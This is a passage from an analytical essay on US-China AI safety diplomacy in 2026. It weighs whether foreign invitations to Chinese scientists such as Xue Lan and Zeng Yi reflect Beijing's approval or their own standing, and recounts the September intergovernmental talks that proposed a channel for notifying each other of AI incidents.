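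Xue returned to a question he had asked in Geneva in 2017, about how the various international efforts on AI would fit together. He told Sanders that such efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slow pace of governance and the rivalry between the major AI powers. He also rejected the idea of an AI race between the United States and China, a remark that Axios reported in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep a superintelligence safe, and that the world was not ready for one.

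How Sanders's staff chose the two is not public. Tegmark may have suggested them, since he had been at Ditchley Park with Zeng and in Shanghai with Xue, and had joined both in a statement against building superintelligence. If so, the invitation came more from the scientists' dialogues than from anything before 2023.

### Beijing's approval and personal standing

The event drew criticism before it began. Fox News pointed out that Xue chaired a committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng also had ties to state-backed bodies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Such complaints reflect a serious objection to treating foreign invitations as a sign of standing. Chinese experts may appear abroad because Beijing approves of them, in which case the invitations mostly reflect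 Beijing's trust in them.

A good deal of evidence supports this. DigiChina notes that all the institutions in CnAISDA are subject to state supervision, and Singer and colleagues write that the presidents of Chinese universities are generally party officials. China's government put Zeng on the safety report's panel. None of the Chinese participants in the dialogues is known as a critic of the government. Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control themselves, so a professor who raises it with foreigners takes little risk. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control, according to a speech MIRI quotes.

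Sanders gave a political reply, telling reporters that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). This is a fair defence of holding the meeting, but it does not show why these two were the right guests.

Approval cannot explain why foreigners, with many acceptable scientists to choose from, kept asking for the same few. Bengio and Russell worked with Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as fellow conveners. Singapore's government, which had its own reasons for staying on good terms with both powers, put Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Tse on the steering committee of a scientific meeting in May 2026, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Contributors formally took part as individuals, which proves little, but repeated choices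 by different foreign hosts are reasonable evidence of these scientists' standing, even if the hosts partly copied one another.

Some of these experts have also signed texts that are awkward for Chinese interests. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement, which called for mandatory pre-release testing of models with dangerous cyber capabilities and for delaying release where necessary. The signatories thought delays particularly important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies are the leading developers of such models, and Fu had defended openness as a safety advantage in her article of February 2025. The disagreement suggests that the group does not simply repeat a common line, although the authorities evidently tolerate both positions.

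Approval therefore works mainly as a condition for taking part, and foreign hosts choose among those who have it. How freely they can choose depends on the forum. They had wide choice at Ditchley Park and on Capitol Hill, but almost none when China named its delegate to Bletchley or its member of the safety report's panel.

### The talks between governments in September 2026

Foreign hosts had no say in whom China sent to its talks with the United States. Both governments were already planning to discuss AI risks when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office linked that plan to his April panel and urged the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and draw up red lines. In early September, Reuters reported in *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) that the United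 States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks.

The talks were part of wider trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who had criticised Sanders's panel in April, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

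No full list of the delegations is public, and none of the Chinese scholars from the dialogues is known to have attended. Their absence would be unsurprising, since economic officials ran the talks. Xue and Fu have good government contacts and could have advised the Chinese team beforehand, but there is no evidence that they did. The proposals were more modest than those of the scientists, who wanted binding limits on what developers may build.

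Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September meeting their first AI dialogue, but officials from both countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The next round was due in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.
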